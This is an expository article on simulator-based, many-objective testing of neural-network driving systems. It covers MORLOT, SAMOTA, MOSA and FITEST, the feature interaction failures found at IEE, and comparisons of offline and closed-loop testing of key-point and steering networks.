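# Online testing of deep neural network systems against several safety requirements at once

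## Testing a system in a closed loop against several requirements

A deep neural network (DNN) is a program that turns inputs such as camera images into outputs through many layers of simple numerical units. The settings of those units are learned from examples rather than written by hand. A DNN-enabled system is one whose behaviour depends on one or more DNNs. Most research on testing these systems concerns automated driving, where two designs are common. A modular system has separate parts for perceiving the road, planning a path and controlling the car, while an end-to-end system uses a single network to map sensor data straight to driving commands (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*).

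### Offline and online testing

Offline testing feeds a network a fixed set of inputs and compares its outputs with known answers. For a steering network the inputs are frames from a dashboard camera, and the answer for each frame is the steering angle that a human driver applied at that moment. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, score such a network mainly by its mean absolute error,

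$$MAE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i|$$

where $\theta_i$ is the recorded angle for frame $i$ and $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the network's prediction. The network's output for one frame has no effect on the next, so engineers call this an open loop.

Online testing runs the network in a closed loop with a simulator. At each time step the simulator renders an image, the network returns a steering angle, the simulator moves the car accordingly, and the next image shows the road from the car's new position. The tester then checks whether the system broke a requirement. In their lane-keeping experiments, Ul Haq and colleagues recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane and counted 1.5 metres or more as a safety violation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses a related term, *conformance testing*, for judging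 an integrated system against explicit requirements instead of judging a component by its accuracy.

Most online testing methods rely on a simulator, because putting an unproven network in charge of a real car is expensive, slow and often dangerous. "Online" here does not mean trying a product out on customers or monitoring it after release. Liao and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and found that the most popular platform was CARLA, an open-source simulator with ready-made towns, traffic, pedestrians and weather. In the same survey, 74% worked on online testing and 55% on offline testing (respondents could pick both), with researchers leaning towards online testing and industry towards offline.

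Offline and online tests can give different results because errors accumulate in a closed loop. Suppose a steering network is wrong by one degree on each of ten frames. Offline, ten errors to the left score the same as five to the left and five to the right. In a closed loop, ten errors to the left can carry the car towards the edge of its lane, and the images along the way may show views missing from the human driver's recording. Ul Haq and colleagues found many safety violations in online tests that offline tests of the same networks had missed.

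### The formal problem

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) precisely defines what an online tester searches for and introduces MORLOT, a tester that changes the scene while the car drives.

Let $d$ be the driving system and $E$ its environment. The environment has static elements $K$, such as roads and buildings, and dynamic elements $X$, such as other vehicles, pedestrians and the weather. If a simulation lasts $J$ time steps, $X^j$ holds the values of all the dynamic elements at step $j$, and a scenario is the sequence

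$$t = \langle X^1, X^2, \dots, X^J \rangle.$$

The ego vehicle, the car that $d$ drives, does not appear in $t$. Its path depends on how $d$ responds to the scene.

For each requirement $r$, the quantity $v(r, d, E, t, j)$ is the degree of violation at step $j$. The system violates $r$ if this number exceeds a threshold $\epsilon_r$ at any step, so only the worst moment of the run matters:

$$v_{max}(r,d,E,t) = \max_{1 \le j \le J} v(r,d,E,t,j).$$

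Given a set $R$ of requirements, the tester seeks a minimal set of scenarios that violates as many of them as possible. A scenario violates requirement $r \in R$ if the maximum degree of violation during the scenario, $v_{max}$, exceeds the threshold $\epsilon_r$.

Suppose a car must stay at least two metres behind the vehicle in front, and $v$ is the negative of the gap in metres. A smaller gap then gives a larger $v$, and the threshold is −2. If the gap over five steps is 9, 6, 3, 1.5 and 4 metres, $v_{max}$ is −1.5. This exceeds −2, so the scenario counts as a violation even though the car had dropped back by the end.

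For each requirement, the tester's objective is to find a scenario in which the system violates it. The objective is covered once the tester finds one. A minimal test suite needs at most one scenario per requirement, and may need fewer because one scenario can cover more than one objective. Researchers score a suite by its effectiveness, the share of requirements that the system violates at least once in the suite. If the system violates two out of six, the score is 0.33. A good driving system may make some violations impossible, so even a good tester may score below 1. *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) therefore uses the score only to compare testers. The paper introduces SAMOTA, a tester that replaces most simulations with predictions that take little computation.

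The experiments on SAMOTA and MORLOT use the same six requirements, as does *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), which replicates the MORLOT study. The replication measures them as follows.

| Requirement for the ego vehicle | What the simulator reports | When it counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to its lane | Distance from the lane's centre | The distance passes the lane boundary |
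| Do not hit other vehicles | Distance to the vehicle in front | The distance falls to zero |
| Do not hit pedestrians | Distance to the pedestrian | The distance falls to zero |
| Do not hit static objects such as traffic signs | Distance to the object | The distance falls to zero |
| Reach the destination in the time allowed | Distance still to go | Some distance remains at the end |
| Obey traffic rules such as red lights | Rule broken, yes or no | The simulator detects a breach |

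The first five give a graded signal, so a tester can tell a near miss from a safe run. The last gives no signal until a violation has happened, which makes it much harder to guide the search towards one.

Testers can usually observe only the car's behavior, not the network's internals, because an outside supplier often builds the driving system.

The formal definition counts every violation equally, however odd the scene that produced it. In the MORLOT experiments, Ul Haq and colleagues ruled out trivial cases, such as a pedestrian who runs into the car, and kept each change to the scene small enough to be physically possible, but they did not require scenes to be likely. They argue that a vehicle rarely drifts out of its lane and back, but that an incapacitated driver could behave that way, and safety calls for conservative tests. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues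 (2026) presented 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at a car maker, who found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret and wanted further constraints to keep them plausible. A rare scene can still expose a fault worth fixing, but an engineer with a long list of faults needs some idea of how often each would arise on the road, and $v_{max}$ does not indicate this.

### Why testing one requirement at a time is wasteful

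Testing six requirements by running a single-requirement tester once for each takes a long time because each simulation is slow. One simulation took about five minutes on average in the MORLOT experiments and five to ten minutes in the SAMOTA experiments.

A four-hour budget at five minutes a run allows 48 runs, or eight for each of six requirements if they are split equally. If the system cannot be made to violate one of the requirements, its eight runs are wasted. This is a realistic concern, because no tester in the MORLOT experiments ever got the car to hit a static object. Runs are also wasted if the first one aimed at pedestrians produces a collision, because the other seven stay reserved for an objective the tester has already covered. Requirements that are hard but possible to violate still get only eight runs each, even though extra runs might expose a violation.

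A tester that pursues all six requirements together can move runs from one to another as results come in. It also gets more out of each run, because a simulation aimed at the pedestrian requirement also measures the distance from the lane's centre. The advantage of an even split is that no single requirement can use up the whole budget. A shared budget lacks that protection, so the rule for choosing what to pursue next matters a great deal.

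Researchers had met this problem before in ordinary software, where a tester wants to exercise every branch, meaning every path that can follow a decision in the code. Working on one branch at a time had already proved inferior by 2015, when *Reformulating Branch Coverage as a Many-Objective Optimization Problem* (Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella, 2015) proposed treating each branch as an objective in a single search. A many-objective search pursues more than three or four objectives at once.

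### Independent and competing objectives

Most methods for handling several objectives come from engineering design, where the objectives compete. For example, making a car lighter usually makes it weaker, so the designer wants to see the range of reasonable compromises. The standard tool is Pareto dominance, in which one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The search keeps the solutions that no other solution dominates, and the designer picks among them.

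A tester needs a separate extreme case for each requirement, however harmless that case is for the others, and has little use for trade-offs between them. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian while keeping perfectly to its lane in one scenario, leaves its lane with nobody near in a second, and passes close to both a pedestrian and the lane boundary in a third. None of these scenarios dominates another, so a search for trade-offs would keep all three. But the third breaks no requirement, and the first two together cover both objectives.

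Ul Haq and colleagues left general multi-objective reinforcement learning out of their MORLOT comparison because it deals with competing objectives, whereas they treat the requirements as independent. Treating them as independent is an approximation. When Giamattei and colleagues ran the same experiments, most collisions with the vehicle in front also involved a lane violation.

### Evolutionary search

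Evolutionary search treats a scenario as a list of values, such as the road type, the time of day, the weather and the speeds of other vehicles. It starts from a population, a small set of scenarios that it usually picks at random, and repeats a cycle:

1. Crossover combines parts of two scenarios into new ones, and mutation alters some of their values at random.
2. The simulator runs each new scenario and returns its fitness, a number for each requirement saying how close the system came to violating it.
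3. Selection keeps the fittest scenarios from the old and new sets as the next generation.

MOSA and FITEST, two algorithms for building test suites, keep an archive of the best scenario for each covered objective and direct the search at the uncovered objectives.

The second step takes nearly all the time. With six scenarios per generation and five minutes per run, one generation takes half an hour, so a four-hour budget covers eight generations, including the initial population. That leaves little room for evolution. The even split described above would leave almost none, since eight runs would cover only one population of six and two offspring.

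Testing is even harder when the scene changes during the run, because the search must fix the whole sequence of changes in advance and can evaluate it only when the simulation ends. MORLOT's set-up allows 17 changes at each step, such as a little more fog or a little less throttle for the vehicle in front, and a run can last up to 2,500 steps. That gives $17^{2500}$ possible sequences, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

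### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning builds the sequence one step at a time. A learning program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. In online testing, the agent is the tester, and the driving system is part of its surroundings. The state includes details such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles, an action is a change to the scene, and the reward serves as the fitness, rising as the system gets closer to a violation. An episode is one complete simulation. In an episode, an agent might start rain, thicken the fog, speed up the vehicle in front so that the ego vehicle accelerates behind it, and then make that vehicle brake hard. Only the last action directly causes the crash, so the agent needs a way to credit the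 earlier ones.

Q-learning does this with a table, the Q-table, which holds an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

$$Q(s_j,a_j) \leftarrow Q(s_j,a_j) + \alpha\left[w_{j+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{j+1},a) - Q(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $w_{j+1}$ is the reward just received. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much each update changes the entry. The first two terms in the bracket form a new estimate by adding the reward just received to the discounted highest value in the table for the next state. Because each update uses the next state's values, the value of a crash gradually spreads back to the actions that led to it.

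Ul Haq and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and $\gamma$ to 0.9 in MORLOT. Suppose an entry is 2, the reward is 1 and the best entry for the next state is 5. The fresh estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the entry moves from 2 to 2.035. Even if the fresh estimate stayed at 5.5, the agent would have to take that action in that state 69 times to close half the gap. A Q-table is therefore useful only if the agent keeps returning to the same states.

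The agent must also try actions that look poor, or it will never discover that some of them are good. Under the usual epsilon-greedy rule, it picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the thresholds $\epsilon_r$) and otherwise the action with the highest entry. In the MORLOT experiments, $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first fifth (48 minutes) of the four-hour budget and then stayed there, so the agent was little different from random testing early on.

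Positions and speeds vary continuously, but a table has separate rows, so the designer has to round the values. Coarse rounding merges states that call for different actions, and fine rounding produces so many states that the agent seldom sees one twice. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimate for every action. Experience in one state then informs the estimates for similar states. To keep the training stable, the agent stores past steps in a buffer and trains on random batches of them, and it computes its fresh estimates with a second copy of the network (the target network), whose weights stay frozen for a number of training steps. The actions must still form a finite list, because the update takes a maximum over all of them.

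### How researchers compare testers

All these methods rely on chance, so a single run of each is weak evidence. Researchers repeat every experiment, ten times for MORLOT and twenty for SAMOTA and for the replication. They also include random testing as a baseline, because a more complex method is only worth using if it beats random choice. In the replication, running three testers on three roads twenty times each, at four hours per run, took 720 hours of computing.

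The Mann-Whitney U test compares two testers. It pools their results, ranks them, and gives the probability (the p-value) that chance alone would separate the two sets of ranks at least as far. It does not assume that the results follow a bell curve, so it suits scores that can take only seven values, from none of six requirements to all six. Comparing more pairs makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. In the SAMOTA study, Ul Haq and colleagues compared each tester with four others, so they used the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual limit of 0.05 by four and counting only p-values below 0.0125 as significant. Giamattei and colleagues first used the Friedman test to check whether any tester in a group differed from the rest, then Dunn's test to find which pairs differed.

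Studies of this kind report Vargha and Delaney's $\hat{A}_{AB}$ because a p-value does not measure how large a difference is. $\hat{A}_{AB}$ is the probability that a randomly chosen run of tester A beats a randomly chosen run of tester B, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. By convention, a value above 0.56 marks a small effect, above 0.64 a medium one and above 0.71 a large one. If A covers 3, 4 and 4 requirements in three runs and B covers 2, 3 and 4, then A wins five of the nine pairings and ties three, which gives 6.5/9, or about 0.72. That counts as a large effect, but three runs each are far too few to rule out luck, so the studies report the p-value as well.

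## Many-objective search with an archive: MOSA and FITEST

FITEST and SAMOTA both build on MOSA, the Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm, which Panichella and colleagues wrote in 2015 for ordinary programs. A test-generation tool produces short pieces of code that call a program, and tries to make them take every branch in it. For each branch, the tool computes a distance that reaches zero when a test takes that branch. If a branch requires a speed above 50, a test that passes in 42 is 8 short. If the program never reaches that decision, the tool adds a penalty for each earlier decision still between the test and the branch.

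The leading method at the time, whole-suite search, added up the distances for all branches to give an entire test suite a single score. Panichella and colleagues instead made each branch a separate objective. A program may have hundreds of branches, and existing many-objective algorithms were designed for fewer than 15 objectives, so they developed a new one, MOSA. In tests on 64 Java classes, MOSA covered significantly more branches than whole-suite search in 66% of the classes. It also used less of the search budget in 62% of the classes where coverage was the same.

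### Why Pareto ranking loses its grip

An evolutionary algorithm has to distinguish better candidate solutions from worse ones. NSGA-II, the best-known algorithm for problems with several objectives, first ranks solutions by Pareto dominance. It puts the solutions that no other solution dominates in the top rank, sets them aside, and repeats the procedure on the rest to fill the lower ranks. With many objectives, nearly all solutions end up in the top rank, so the ranking does little to distinguish them.

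Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, work out how quickly this happens. Take two solutions at random, and assume that the objectives are independent and that ties never occur. On each of $m$ objectives, either solution has an even chance of being the better one, so a given solution wins on all of them with probability $1/2^m$. Either of the two could be the winner, which gives

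$$P(\text{one dominates the other}) = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^m} = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}}.$$

On average, one scenario dominates the other in one pair out of two with two objectives, and in one pair out of 32 with six. A population of six scenarios contains 15 pairs, so the average number of pairs with a dominant scenario is seven or eight with two objectives and fewer than one with six.

Allmendinger and colleagues also counted the Pareto-optimal solutions in artificial problems with ten yes-or-no variables. Under 5% of all solutions were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) describes how an evolutionary search then goes through generation after generation in which few or no solutions dominate any other. Selection then has almost no basis for preferring one solution over another.

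The formula probably underestimates how often dominance occurs in driving. Positive correlation between objectives makes dominance more likely, and driving requirements overlap, as lane violations and collisions did in the MORLOT replication.

When dominance ranks solutions equally, NSGA-II prefers those in thinly populated regions. It sorts the solutions on each objective and measures the gap between each solution's two neighbours, called the crowding distance. This works well with two objectives, because non-dominated solutions sorted on one objective are in reverse order on the other, so neighbours in the sorted list lie close together. *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (2025) points out that with three or more objectives, neighbours in the sorted list need not be close. A solution can then have a crowding distance of zero even though nothing lies near it, so the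 tie-breaker fails as well as the ranking.

### How MOSA selects tests

MOSA starts from a random population, an empty archive and a list of uncovered objectives that at first contains all of them. Each generation then goes as follows:

1. Crossover and mutation produce new tests from the current population. The tool runs them and measures their distance from each objective.
2. Any test that covers an objective on the list goes into the archive, and MOSA strikes that objective off the list.
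3. For each objective still on the list, MOSA finds the closest test among parents and offspring together. These tests enter the next generation ahead of all others.
4. If places remain, MOSA fills them from the other tests in order of Pareto rank, looking only at the uncovered objectives.

Step 3, the preference criterion, restores the selection pressure that dominance loses. It selects the test that comes closest to each uncovered branch, however badly that test does on the other branches. A test that is fairly close to every branch but closest to none is not considered until step 4. If two tests are equally close, MOSA selects the shorter one. The archive also replaces a stored test when a shorter one covers the same branch, since a person may later have to read the test.

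*Automated Test Case Generation as a Many-Objective Optimisation Problem* (Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella, 2018) extends MOSA with DynaMOSA, which changes which objectives the search pursues as it runs. Some branches are nested inside others, and a test cannot take the inner branch without first taking the outer one. DynaMOSA leaves the inner branch out of the search until a test has covered the outer one. A flat list of driving requirements has no such nesting (a car need not leave its lane before it can run a red light), so DynaMOSA would have no objectives to postpone.

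### FITEST's changes for slow simulations

A driving simulation takes minutes, while a unit test usually takes a fraction of a second. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) first tried MOSA, with its default population of 50, on a driving system, and ten generations took more than 24 hours. Their own algorithm, FITEST (Feature Interaction TESTing), keeps MOSA's archive and preference criterion but runs fewer simulations.

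The main change is to drop step 4. Only the scenario closest to each uncovered objective survives, so the population can never be larger than the number of uncovered objectives. It is smaller when one scenario is the closest to more than one objective. The population also tends to shrink as the search covers objectives, whereas MOSA keeps its population size constant.

FITEST's starting population has only one scenario per objective. Random scenarios in such a small population could easily turn out alike, for example with every pedestrian walking slowly from the same side. FITEST therefore uses adaptive random search, which draws scenarios at random but tries to keep their lists of values as far apart as possible.

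The other changes suit scenarios made of numbers instead of code. Crossover blends the numerical values of two parents, and mutation adds a small random amount drawn from a normal distribution. Either can produce scenarios that make no sense, such as one where the leading car starts behind the ego vehicle, so a correction step replaces the invalid values with new ones drawn from the permitted range.

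Ul Haq and colleagues later applied both MOSA and FITEST to DNN-enabled driving in their SAMOTA study. They note that testers typically set MOSA's population size to the number of objectives. With that setting, the two algorithms differ mainly in FITEST's diverse initial population and the way its population shrinks during the search.

### A worked example

The invented figures below show how far the system was from violating each of three requirements in four scenarios. They are scaled so that 0 means the system violated the requirement.

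| Scenario | Keep to the lane | Do not hit the pedestrian | Do not hit the vehicle in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

No scenario here dominates another, so Pareto ranking would put all four in the top rank. Ranking by row total would put C first, because it has the lowest total (0.95), but C violates no requirement.

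Scenario A violates the lane requirement, so the search archives it and drops the lane objective. Of the two objectives that remain, B is closest to hitting the pedestrian and D is closest to hitting the vehicle, so both survive. FITEST keeps only these two. If MOSA had three places to fill, it would also keep C, because on the two remaining objectives B dominates A and nothing dominates C. Under either algorithm, A leaves the population but stays in the archive.

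Suppose FITEST now crosses B with D and gets two new scenarios. In E, the car swerves out of its lane and hits the pedestrian. In F, it comes within 0.10 of hitting the vehicle in front. E goes into the archive for the pedestrian requirement, which leaves only the vehicle objective on the list. F is the closest scenario to meeting that objective, so only F survives.

The archive now holds A and E, although E alone breaks both requirements. An archive is small, with at most one scenario per objective, but it is not necessarily the minimal suite that the formal problem requires. An engineer who wants the minimal suite can remove A without running another simulation.

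The example also shows a drawback of shrinking the population. With only F left, crossover has no second parent, so further progress depends on mutation. MOSA could still combine F with other scenarios, but would need more simulations per generation.

### Feature interaction failures

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues built FITEST to find a particular kind of fault. Their subject, SafeDrive, came from IEE, a company in Luxembourg, and has four features:

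- Cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.
- Emergency braking avoids collisions with objects other than pedestrians.
- Pedestrian protection brakes for people in the road.
- Traffic sign recognition obeys stop signs and speed limits.

All four can command the brake and the throttle, so their commands can conflict. For example, cruise control may command acceleration to follow the car ahead just as pedestrian protection commands braking for a pedestrian who has stepped out. An integration component selects which command reaches the car.

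A feature interaction failure occurs when the complete system violates a requirement that the responsible feature would have met by itself. If the car hits a pedestrian with all four features running, but stops in time in the same scenario with only pedestrian protection running, the fault lies in how the features combine. If it hits the pedestrian in both cases, the fault probably lies in pedestrian protection, and FITEST does not target faults of that kind.

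The search measures three distances at every time step. The first is the ordinary branch distance, applied to the integration component's code. The second is the unsafe overriding distance, which reaches zero when the integration component replaces a feature's command with a less safe one, such as weaker braking. The third is the failure distance, which reaches zero when the system violates a requirement. For collisions, it is the gap between the car and the pedestrian or vehicle. For speed limits, it is the inverse of the car's excess speed, reaching zero once the car is 10 km/h over the limit.

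These distances come in different units, so FITEST converts each one with $x/(x+1)$, which squeezes any value from zero upwards into the range from 0 to 1. It then stacks them. For branch $j$ and requirement $l$, whose responsible feature is $f$, the score at time step $i$ is

$$\Omega_{j,l}(i) = \begin{cases} BD_j(i) + 2 & \text{if the system has not taken branch } j \\ UOD_f(i) + 1 & \text{if it has, without unsafely overriding } f \\ FD_l(i) & \text{if it has done both} \end{cases}$$

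where $BD$, $UOD$ and $FD$ are the converted branch, overriding and failure distances. The scenario's score is the lowest value over all time steps.

Suppose the relevant branch runs while pedestrian protection commands 60% braking. If the integration component brakes at 80%, it overrides the feature in the safe direction. The difference of 20 points converts to 20/21, or about 0.95, and the score is 1.95. If it brakes at only 40%, the override is unsafe, and the failure distance determines the score. With the pedestrian four metres away, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. If there is a collision, the score is 0.

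In FITEST, a near miss doesn't improve a scenario's score until the integration component has made an unsafe choice. This staging resembles how DynaMOSA treats nested branches, but FITEST builds the stages into the score and includes every objective in the search from the start.

FITEST has one objective for every combination of branch and requirement, so a component with ten branches and five requirements would have 50 objectives. Some are impossible to cover, because the system may never be able to violate a certain requirement while taking a certain branch. The tester cannot know in advance which ones, so FITEST includes them all.

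### What the FITEST experiment showed

IEE's engineers had written two sets of rules for settling conflicts between the features, which gave two systems to test, SafeDrive1 and SafeDrive2. Both ran in PreScan, a simulator that models the physics of the car and its surroundings. Each scenario had a car ahead, a pedestrian crossing the road and one traffic sign. The search could vary their starting positions, the speeds of the cars and the pedestrian, the pedestrian's walking direction, and the fog level (one of ten). It set all these values before the simulation began.

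Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran FITEST with its own objectives and with two simpler sets. The first simpler set rewarded only taking branches, while the second also rewarded violating requirements after taking them, but gave no credit for unsafe overriding. They ran each combination of system and objectives 20 times for 12 hours, which took 60 days of computing in total. The table gives the average number of feature interaction failures found per run.

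| What the objectives rewarded | SafeDrive1 | SafeDrive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and violations | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches, unsafe overriding and violations | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every run executed every branch of the integration component, including runs that found few or no failures. Executing a branch was easy and gave little evidence of whether the choice made there was safe.

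After two hours, the three sets of objectives still showed no statistically significant difference in performance. From the third hour onwards, FITEST's own objectives performed significantly better than the other two sets on both systems, with large effect sizes. The results stopped improving after about ten hours.

The comparison slightly favors the full objectives, because only they include a term for unsafe overriding and the experiment counted only failures caused by feature interactions. The simpler objectives may have led to crashes that were not counted because a single feature caused them. The count is still the right measure for an engineer who has to repair the integration component.

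The experiment tested FITEST's objectives but not its search algorithm, which was the same in all three rows of the table. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues chose not to compare it with other algorithms, arguing that MOSA had already beaten several rivals in unit testing and that their changes met practical needs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the diverse initial population or the shrinking population finds more failures than MOSA would in the same 12 hours. In later comparisons, Ul Haq and colleagues found SAMOTA significantly more effective than either MOSA or FITEST within the same simulation budget, and MORLOT outperformed both on long sequences of scene changes.

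SafeDrive also differs from the systems in those later studies. It consists of models built in Simulink, an engineering tool for describing control systems, and Ben Abdessalem and colleagues do not present its features as neural networks. FITEST treats each feature as a black box, so a DNN could replace one. However, FITEST requires access to the code of the integration component, and an end-to-end driving network has no such component.

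The best evidence that the failures mattered came from IEE. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues picked four of the failing scenarios at random and showed the company's engineers two videos of each, one with the complete system and one with only the responsible feature. The engineers agreed that interactions had caused all four failures. They had not known about any of these failures and could suggest changes to the integration rules that would prevent them. Four is a small sample, but because the choice was random, the researchers were not showing only their best finds. Two years later, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and Nejati, 2020) addressed how to make such repairs automatically.

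### What an archive keeps and what it discards

Without an archive, an evolutionary search has to use its population both to store the violations it has found and to supply parents for new scenarios, and these uses conflict. In the worked example, scenario A was a poor parent once the lane requirement was covered, but it was also the only lane violation found so far. The search would have to keep A in every generation or risk losing it. With an archive, the search can drop A from the population without losing it, and the tester can stop at any time and still have a scenario for every covered objective.

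Removing covered objectives from the list also frees simulations for the others, but an objective that is impossible to cover, because the system never breaks that requirement, stays on the list to the end. The scenario that comes closest to breaking the requirement remains a parent. As the search covers the easier objectives, the impossible ones make up a growing share of the list and take a growing share of the simulations. This may partly explain why FITEST's results levelled off after ten hours, though they would also have levelled off if there were no more failures to find.

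The main loss is variety in the failures found. Suppose a car hits one pedestrian at night because its perception network misses dark clothing, and another in daylight because its planner misjudges how fast a child is running. The two faults need separate repairs, but both collisions violate the same requirement, so the archive keeps only one scenario and the search stops looking for others. In the version that Ul Haq and colleagues describe, a more severe violation can still replace the stored one, but the search no longer selects parents to find one, so it would do so only by chance.

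FITEST's original objectives reduce the problem because they let the archive hold a separate pedestrian collision for each branch of the integration component. With one objective per requirement, as in the later driving studies, the archive can hold at most six scenarios for six requirements. Test suite effectiveness does not measure the loss of other scenarios either.

Saving a record of every simulation adds little overhead and preserves any second failure that the search finds by accident. To look for a second failure deliberately, the tester can repair the first fault and rerun the search with another full search budget, or divide the requirement into narrower ones, such as avoiding pedestrian collisions by day and by night. Narrower requirements add objectives, and each new objective needs its own simulations.

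## Offline tests compared with closed-loop tests: key-point and steering networks

MOSA and FITEST need only a list of objectives and a fitness function for each one, so testers can also use them offline. In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020) applied them to a network that locates 27 key points, such as points on the eyes and mouth, in a picture of a driver's face. IEE, which supplied SafeDrive, was developing the network for a system that works out where the driver is looking and warns the driver, or takes control of the car, if the driver stops watching the road. Unlike a steering network's output, this network's output does not change the next picture, so testing it on separate images loses little compared with closed-loop testing.

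### A search with 27 objectives

The network's error for one key point is the distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the height or width of the face, whichever is larger. IEE treats an error of 0.05 or more as severe, which is 10 pixels on a face 200 pixels high. The network's average error on 2,738 test images was 0.018, well below that threshold. But the average can be low even when one of the 27 key points is badly wrong. If 26 points are off by 0.01 and the last by 0.20, the average is only 0.017. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore gave each key point its own objective, which was to find an image in which the network severely mispredicts that point.

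IEE's engineers had built 3D heads with the modelling tools MakeHuman and Blender and marked the key points on the surface of each head. The simulator can therefore calculate the true key-point positions in any image it renders, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The search chose one of ten heads and set its roll, pitch and yaw, each between −30° and +30°. Rendering one image took about six seconds.

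Ul Haq and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times for two hours. Random search covered 41% of the objectives on average, while the many-objective algorithms covered more than 93%, and every one of their runs beat every random run. MOSA covered all 27 objectives in at least one run. It also significantly outperformed FITEST, with a large effect size (0.84), probably because FITEST's shrinking population explores less. The original FITEST experiment did not compare it with MOSA, and the result may not carry over to driving, where each test takes far longer.

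Closed-loop tests take much longer than offline tests. Five of the two-hour offline runs produced 3,854 images, or about 770 per run. At five minutes per driving simulation, two hours allow 24 scenarios, fewer than the 27 in a first generation.

Ul Haq and colleagues use the 93% only to compare algorithms, and it is not a failure rate. Some key points lie in shadow, where retraining would not help the network find them. A system that relies on the network has to handle these cases another way, for example by ignoring key points in shadowed areas.

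### Rules for when the network fails

An engineer also needs to know what the failing images have in common. Ul Haq and colleagues fitted a regression tree for each key point, using all 3,854 images, not just those in the archives. A regression tree splits the images by one setting at a time until those in each group have similar errors. The trees predicted a key point's error to within 0.01 on average and had about 26 nodes each, few enough for a person to read. The table shows four of the rules for key point 26, on the mouth, for one of the ten heads.

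| Posture of the head | Average error |
|---|---|
| Pitch below 18.41° | 0.04 |
| Pitch at least 18.41°, roll below −22.31°, yaw below 17.06° | 0.26 |
| The same pitch and roll, yaw from 17.06° to 19° | 0.71 |
| The same pitch and roll, yaw of 19° or more | 0.36 |

The rules show where the error is large but not why. One picture that fitted the third rule had an error of 0.89, and Ul Haq and colleagues suspected that a shadow had caused it. They confirmed this by rendering the same head in the same posture with the light moved.

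Other weaknesses came from the training data. Key point 7, one of the worst, was visible in 79% of the training images, against 84% for the matching point on the other side of the face. The mouth points were visible in more than 92%, but mouths open, close and vary in size, so the points' positions are harder to learn. In response to these and earlier test results, IEE added more varied heads to the training data and doubled the network's number of hidden layers. The tests also exposed a fault in the simulator, which had placed some of the "true" key points slightly out of position.

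### Two ways to test a steering network

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested two steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, both offline and online in the same 50 scenarios. In the extended 2021 study, Ul Haq and colleagues added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios.

All three networks came from a competition run by Udacity, an online education company. Autumn works from the apparent motion between frames, while Chauffeur and Komanda have a form of memory for earlier frames. The competition's data consisted of 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images from a dashboard camera, all recorded in sunny weather. On the test images, the average errors were about 0.9° for Autumn, 1.4° for Chauffeur and 1.0° for Komanda.

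The scenarios ran in PreScan, the simulator from the FITEST experiment. Each scenario specified up to 32 attributes of the road, vehicles, weather and surroundings, and together the 90 scenarios covered every pair of attribute values. For the offline test, the simulator drove the car along the road and recorded each image with the steering angle that the road required. The network then predicted an angle for each image. In the online test, the network steered the car through the same scenario.

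Ul Haq and colleagues set a pass mark for each kind of test so that they could compare the results. A network passed online if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's centre, a stricter limit than the 1.5 metres they count as leaving the lane. It passed offline if its mean absolute error was below 2.5°, a threshold chosen to match the one-metre limit. At 30 km/h, a car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. If the car points 2.5° off course for that distance, it ends up 22.5 × sin 2.5°, or 0.98 metres, to one side.

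| Study and network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Autumn | 4 | 22 | 0 | 24 | 44% |
| 2019, Chauffeur | 9 | 17 | 0 | 24 | 34% |
| 2021, Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| 2021, Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| 2021, Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

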